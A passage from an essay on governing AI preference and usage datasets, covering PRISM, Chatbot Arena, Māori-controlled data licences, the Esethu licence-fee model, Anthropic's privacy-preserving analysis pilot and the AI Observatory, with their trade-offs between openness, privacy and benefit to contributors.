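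The contributors to a living dataset also change, which can look like a change of opinion. Suppose 90% of religious contributors and 30% of the others prefer a religious reply to a grieving user. If religious people make up 20% of contributors one year and 40% the next, support for the religious reply rises from 42% to 54%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can detect this if the dataset records religion, or if enough of the same people contribute in both years. ShareLM's random codes allow the second check but not the first, because its optional survey covers only age, gender and country.

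Researchers who cite a dataset that is still being updated need to say which version they used. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) notes that many versions of the Chatbot Arena data exist because collection never stopped, and it uses several of them. Two papers that report results "on Chatbot Arena" may have used conversations from different years.

Upkeep is the other weakness. ShareGPT, an earlier extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations, collected more than 400,000 of them and published 90,000 before its service shut down. Collective Cognition, a similar project, is also inactive. A dataset that is still being updated needs staff for as long as updates continue, while one that is no longer updated needs little more than a website to host it and someone to answer removal requests.

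### Volunteers, credit and payment

Volunteers can extend a dataset to languages that paid platforms hardly reach. The research arm of the AI company Cohere coordinated the Aya project, in which about 3,000 people from 119 countries wrote or edited some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. Aya's data are meant for training models to follow instructions and don't record preferences between answers. A preference dataset built the same way could include people who can't read English, whom PRISM and Collective Alignment 1 left out.

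Aya recognised its busiest contributors on leaderboards, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues plan to show people how many conversations they have contributed. Such rewards suit a project that mainly needs more text. In a preference dataset, they could lead to a few very active people supplying most of the judgements, as happened in Anthropic's early data. Rewarding people for bringing in speakers of a language the dataset lacks would make more sense.

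Public credit also conflicts with privacy. If PRISM's team thanked all 1,500 participants by name, a stranger trying to work out who wrote a conversation could narrow the search to those names. Giving each participant a private certificate would be safer.

Payment is the usual alternative. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Prolific users who had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days received $5 for their existing conversations and $1 for the file listing the answers they had rated. These ratings are valuable because they come from everyday use, but a thumbs down doesn't show which answer the person would have preferred. Participants are also paid only once, however much money somebody later makes from the data.

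### What a licence can control

Open download is the simplest form of access. Anyone can copy PRISM's files and start work the same day, which helps explain why so many researchers have used the dataset. But the PRISM team can't know who has a copy or how they are using it.

The builder of a preference dataset may not control all of its contents. Chatbot Arena's releases, like PRISM, have different terms for prompts and answers. *Feedback Forensics* reports that users' prompts have an open licence, while the models' answers fall under the terms of the companies that supplied the models. A judgement that answer A is better than answer B is of little use without the answers, so these companies keep some influence over what others can do with the data. Hosting sites also often omit or misstate licences, so anyone using a dataset should check the original release.

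A non-commercial licence is difficult to enforce. A company that trains a chatbot on PRISM's scores doesn't have to publish them, and the chatbot's answers will rarely show which data it was trained on. PRISM's creators would probably need a leak or an admission to prove a breach.

Disclosure rules could help. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. For models that were on the market before then, companies have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including alignment. Companies must name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most, and must say whether they used private datasets, their own users' data or AI-generated data.

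A preference dataset will rarely be large enough to be named in the summary. The template counts a public dataset as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, used to train the model. PRISM's 68,371 answers average 89 words each, or about 6 million in total. For a model trained on a trillion words from public datasets, the threshold would be 30 billion words, about 5,000 times PRISM's total. A participant who reads the summary may learn that the company used public datasets, but probably not that it used the one they contributed to. Requiring developers to name every preference dataset, whatever its size, would add only a short list.

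### Access by application

Dataset builders can also ask people to apply for access. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a record of AI agents working together in a virtual environment, is an example from outside preference research. Applicants describe their intended use, and a person reviews each request. Users need written permission to train AI systems on the data, must not try to identify anyone, and must report their publications.

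These terms are stricter than those of *sharetrawl*, a collection of chatbot conversations that people had published online. Its users also apply for access and promise not to identify anyone, but they may train models for non-commercial purposes if they filter the data first.

If users must apply for access, the builder has a list of them and can tell them about a correction or a withdrawal. But applications take time, and a builder who reviews them alone could turn down a researcher who wants to look for flaws in the dataset. A committee that includes outsiders and some participants would be less likely to do this, especially if it published its criteria, answered by a deadline and gave reasons for refusals. Such a committee would usually cost more than a preference dataset's budget allows, so several datasets could share one.

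### Trustees

In a data trust, trustees look after data for the benefit of other people. In a data cooperative, the people who supply the data are members and can vote on its use. An agreement over Māori radio recordings in New Zealand shows how trustees can work in practice, although the archive involved was not set up to manage AI data.

Te Hiku Media, a charitable organisation that belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, wanted to train speech tools on old broadcasts by RNZ, the national public broadcaster. An independent charitable trust called Ngā Taonga looks after the recordings. As RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) explains, RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori people and tribes, and the three organisations settled on four conditions:

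- nobody may make money from access to the recordings
- Te Hiku receives only material that RNZ has already broadcast and that has no restrictions
- nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed
- a review will check whether the tools have become better at handling dialects and at transcribing names no longer in use

The first recordings came from a collection that was already public, so the arrangement began with low-risk material. RNZ also plans to use Te Hiku's tools in its own work.

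The fourth condition would be worth copying for preference data because it links access to a benefit that somebody can check. For example, a developer that uses a dataset with many Indian participants could agree to test whether its model then works better for people in India.

Trustees need funding, so they aren't automatically independent. Ngā Taonga gets most of its money from public bodies. A cooperative would give participants more direct control, but people who spent an hour or so on a study may not vote years later. A small group of active members could then make decisions for everyone.

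### Community ownership

Some Indigenous groups want to control data as communities. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles in 2019. "Collective benefit" means Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, and "authority to control" means they should govern its use. "Responsibility" requires people who work with the data to show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination, and "ethics" means those peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. Each community has to turn the principles into rules, because they are not a licence.

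Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes a licence for its Māori language data based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the data's caretaker, not its owner. It doesn't release the data openly, handles requests according to Māori customs, and returns any benefit to the communities the data came from. It opposes open release mainly because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from it, so outsiders with more money and computing power would gain most.

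Developers can use some of Te Hiku's software without receiving the underlying recordings. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that developers must first sign a legally binding agreement. It forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and using the software to build collections of Māori text or speech. The agreement gives Te Hiku protection that New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't, because the Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights.

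Te Hiku's speech recognition for Māori is 92% accurate and outperforms attempts by large technology companies, according to a *Time* report cited in Cleary's *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (2024). This shows that a community can build a good product without opening its data, but not that the licence made the product better. Te Hiku does credit the trust it has built with Māori communities for its success in gathering recordings. A government innovation lab has also adopted the licence as its default for cultural content (Digital.govt.nz, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*).

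Community-controlled datasets still need funding. A seven-year government grant that began in 2020 supports Papa Reo, Te Hiku's main language technology project, so Te Hiku will soon need to renew or replace it.

### Licence fees that pay for more data

A South African project hopes to fund its dataset from licence fees. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence for recordings of isiXhosa, a language with about 8 million native speakers in South Africa. Research use is free. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies. All proceeds must go towards producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language.

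The first dataset contains 10 hours of speech from eight people. Rajab and colleagues used it to improve an existing speech recognition model, and the share of words the model got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The financial case is much weaker. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter, which would total about 16% of that cost over the year. At the same cost per hour, this would fund only 1.6 more hours. Reaching 893 hours would require far higher income or far cheaper recording.

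The exemption for African companies is also hard to define. A company qualifies if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. A foreign company might pass the first test by setting up a local subsidiary. The original eight speakers received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate for their work, but because the fees pay for new recordings, they benefit financially from those fees only if the project hires them again.

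### What would change for preference data

The Te Hiku and Esethu licences govern language and speech data. Speakers of a language often have institutions that can plausibly act for them, such as the five tribes behind Te Hiku. PRISM's participants, however, lived in 38 countries and had little in common beyond using Prolific. If its eight Indigenous participants come from different peoples, no single body could approve the use of all their data.

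The benefits of preference data are also harder to return to the people who contributed it. A tool that transcribes Māori helps Māori speakers directly, but if a company uses PRISM to make its chatbot slightly more pleasant, most of the benefit goes to the company and its users, few of whom took part. Speech recordings probably keep their value longer, while judgements of 2023 chatbots become less useful as models improve.

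Community ownership best suits a preference dataset that one community builds for its own purposes. A Māori organisation could collect judgements of how a chatbot should discuss death and mourning in Māori, set the conditions for using them, and test the resulting model itself. The organisation would still need to protect members who disagree with the majority, for instance by stopping leaders from deleting judgements they dislike.

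For a dataset with scattered participants, a fee for commercial use seems more practical. If a company paid £100,000 to use PRISM, dividing the money equally would give each of the 1,500 participants £67. At the original average pay of about £10.50, the same sum could pay around 9,500 new participants, before platform fees and staff costs. Recruiting people from missing countries would improve the dataset more, but the original participants, whose work earned the money, would receive nothing. The builder could ask participants at the start which they would prefer.

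Nobody knows whether companies would pay that much. They can already generate AI feedback cheaply, and a high fee might lead them to rely on it more.

### Analysis without release

An organisation can also keep the data and let outsiders ask questions about it. Anthropic (2026) tried this with conversations between people and Claude. A group at Stanford University, a group at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without receiving any transcripts.

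The researchers wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude answered them for every conversation, and a tool called Anthropic Insights grouped similar answers. The researchers received a description of each group and the number of conversations in it. The tool dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the outside groups chose their questions with technical help from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which had the final say on what data to share. By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information and research accuracy, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

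In each study, Anthropic redacted or removed groups of answers covering about 3–4% of the conversations, mostly groups that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic may well have been right, but the researchers couldn't check this against the conversations.

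The lack of transcripts also affects the findings. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential work to Claude, but this depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if a question asks for one. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude's data.

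A team at Imperial College London tested the privacy protection by trying for two weeks to identify users from the results. It failed, although it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Totals can still reveal something about a single conversation. In Anthropic's example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration.

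Access was far from equal, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. It also paid for the analysis. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't decided how far it can expand the programme. Even so, the pilot gave outsiders more independence than they get from OpenAI's Signals, a set of usage statistics for which OpenAI chooses what to measure.

### The AI Observatory

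The AI Observatory uses data from outside the AI companies. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the Observatory's researchers combined conversations from seven existing datasets collected with users' consent. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) explains that they released labels for 145 features, such as the topic and style of each exchange. They did not republish the conversations themselves.

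| | Anthropic's pilot | AI Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | About 250,000 per study | 24,521 |
| Models | Claude | 52, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok |
| Period | April–May 2026 | 2023–2025 |
| What outsiders receive | Descriptions of groups of conversations, with counts | Labels for individual messages and conversations |
| Checking labels against conversations | Not possible for outsiders | Possible where the source dataset is available |

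The Observatory's team also applied the filter from Anthropic's reports on AI and work to its own collection and found that it would remove 48% of the conversations. Sexual content appeared in 16.7% of the removed conversations, compared with 2.4% in Anthropic's analysis. A reader who treated Anthropic's reports as a picture of all AI use could therefore miss a lot, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic hid anything, since the reports were about the economy.

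The Observatory also has gaps, because people may hesitate to donate sensitive conversations and its seven sources attracted different kinds of users. Dai calls the project "heroic" but sees fundamental challenges in reconstructing companies' data from outside. He is cautiously optimistic about Anthropic's programme. The two are best used together, because a finding that appears in both is less likely to result from one company's filter or one group of volunteers.

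Both projects hold usage data, which mostly show what people asked for, not which of several answers they preferred. The pilot's method could also work for preference data. A host could report how many participants in each country preferred a religious reply without releasing any conversations. But a rule that drops small groups would exclude minorities, such as PRISM's eight Indigenous participants, from the results, and outsiders couldn't read their reasons. Researchers who want to test a new training method would also need the individual judgements, or a host willing to run the training for them.

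### Openness and control

Openness makes mistakes easier to find and helps researchers without connections, whom a company might never invite into its pilot. Restrictions can weaken both advantages, and they don't always stop a determined company.

Control over access is most valuable when nobody can undo a mistake, such as publishing a conversation that identifies its author. Failing to share profits with contributors is also unfair, but a dataset's builder can address that through fees or better pay without hiding the data from researchers. Te Hiku would reply that free research access also favours well-funded outsiders. That argument is strong when the data records a language whose speakers are building their own tools, but weaker when it records the opinions of 1,500 people who have no common project.

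Most builders can set different access rules for different parts of a dataset. They could openly publish the prompts they wrote themselves, the models' answers where the licences allow it, and the scores with only broad personal details. Researchers who need full conversations or detailed profiles could apply to a committee. This would have suited PRISM, whose scores are much less revealing than its conversations. Anyone could still check its main statistics, and the team would know which researchers to contact when a participant withdrew.
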